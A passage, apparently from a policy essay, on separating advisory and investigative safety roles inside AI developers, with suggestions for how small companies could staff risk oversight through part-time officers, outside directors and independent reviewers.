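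A waiting period covers people who change jobs. If the March adviser became the company's investigator in July, they still should not handle the August complaint. A fixed one-year period is simple, but it suits AI badly because some safeguards last for several years and others for a few months. It would make more sense to disqualify someone for as long as the company still uses the safeguard they worked on.

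### What a small developer could do

A developer with 40 employees can't reasonably employ three risk officers. The inspector general's guidance allows compliance leadership to vary with an organisation's size, as Crowell & Moring note, and bank regulators make a similar exception for small banks.

A small developer could ask one employee to advise and monitor part-time, and have the chief executive approve releases in writing. Complaints about either of them would go to an outside director, who could hire an investigator when necessary. Two investigations a year, each taking ten days at $3,000 a day, would cost $60,000, probably much less than another senior employee.

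The company could also hire an outside expert to review its riskiest releases in advance. Two small developers could review each other's work for free, but they may be competitors, and each would have a reason to be lenient because the other will soon review its work. A university researcher with no stake in either company would be a safer choice.

The outside director needs to be independent. If the chief executive is a founder who controls the board and chose the director, complaints will go to someone the founder can remove. Investors could insist on a director the founder cannot dismiss alone.

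The number of employees is also a poor guide to how much a developer needs to separate the two duties. A small team with enough computing power can train a dangerous model, and a company with 40 employees and a $500 million computing budget can afford a second risk officer.
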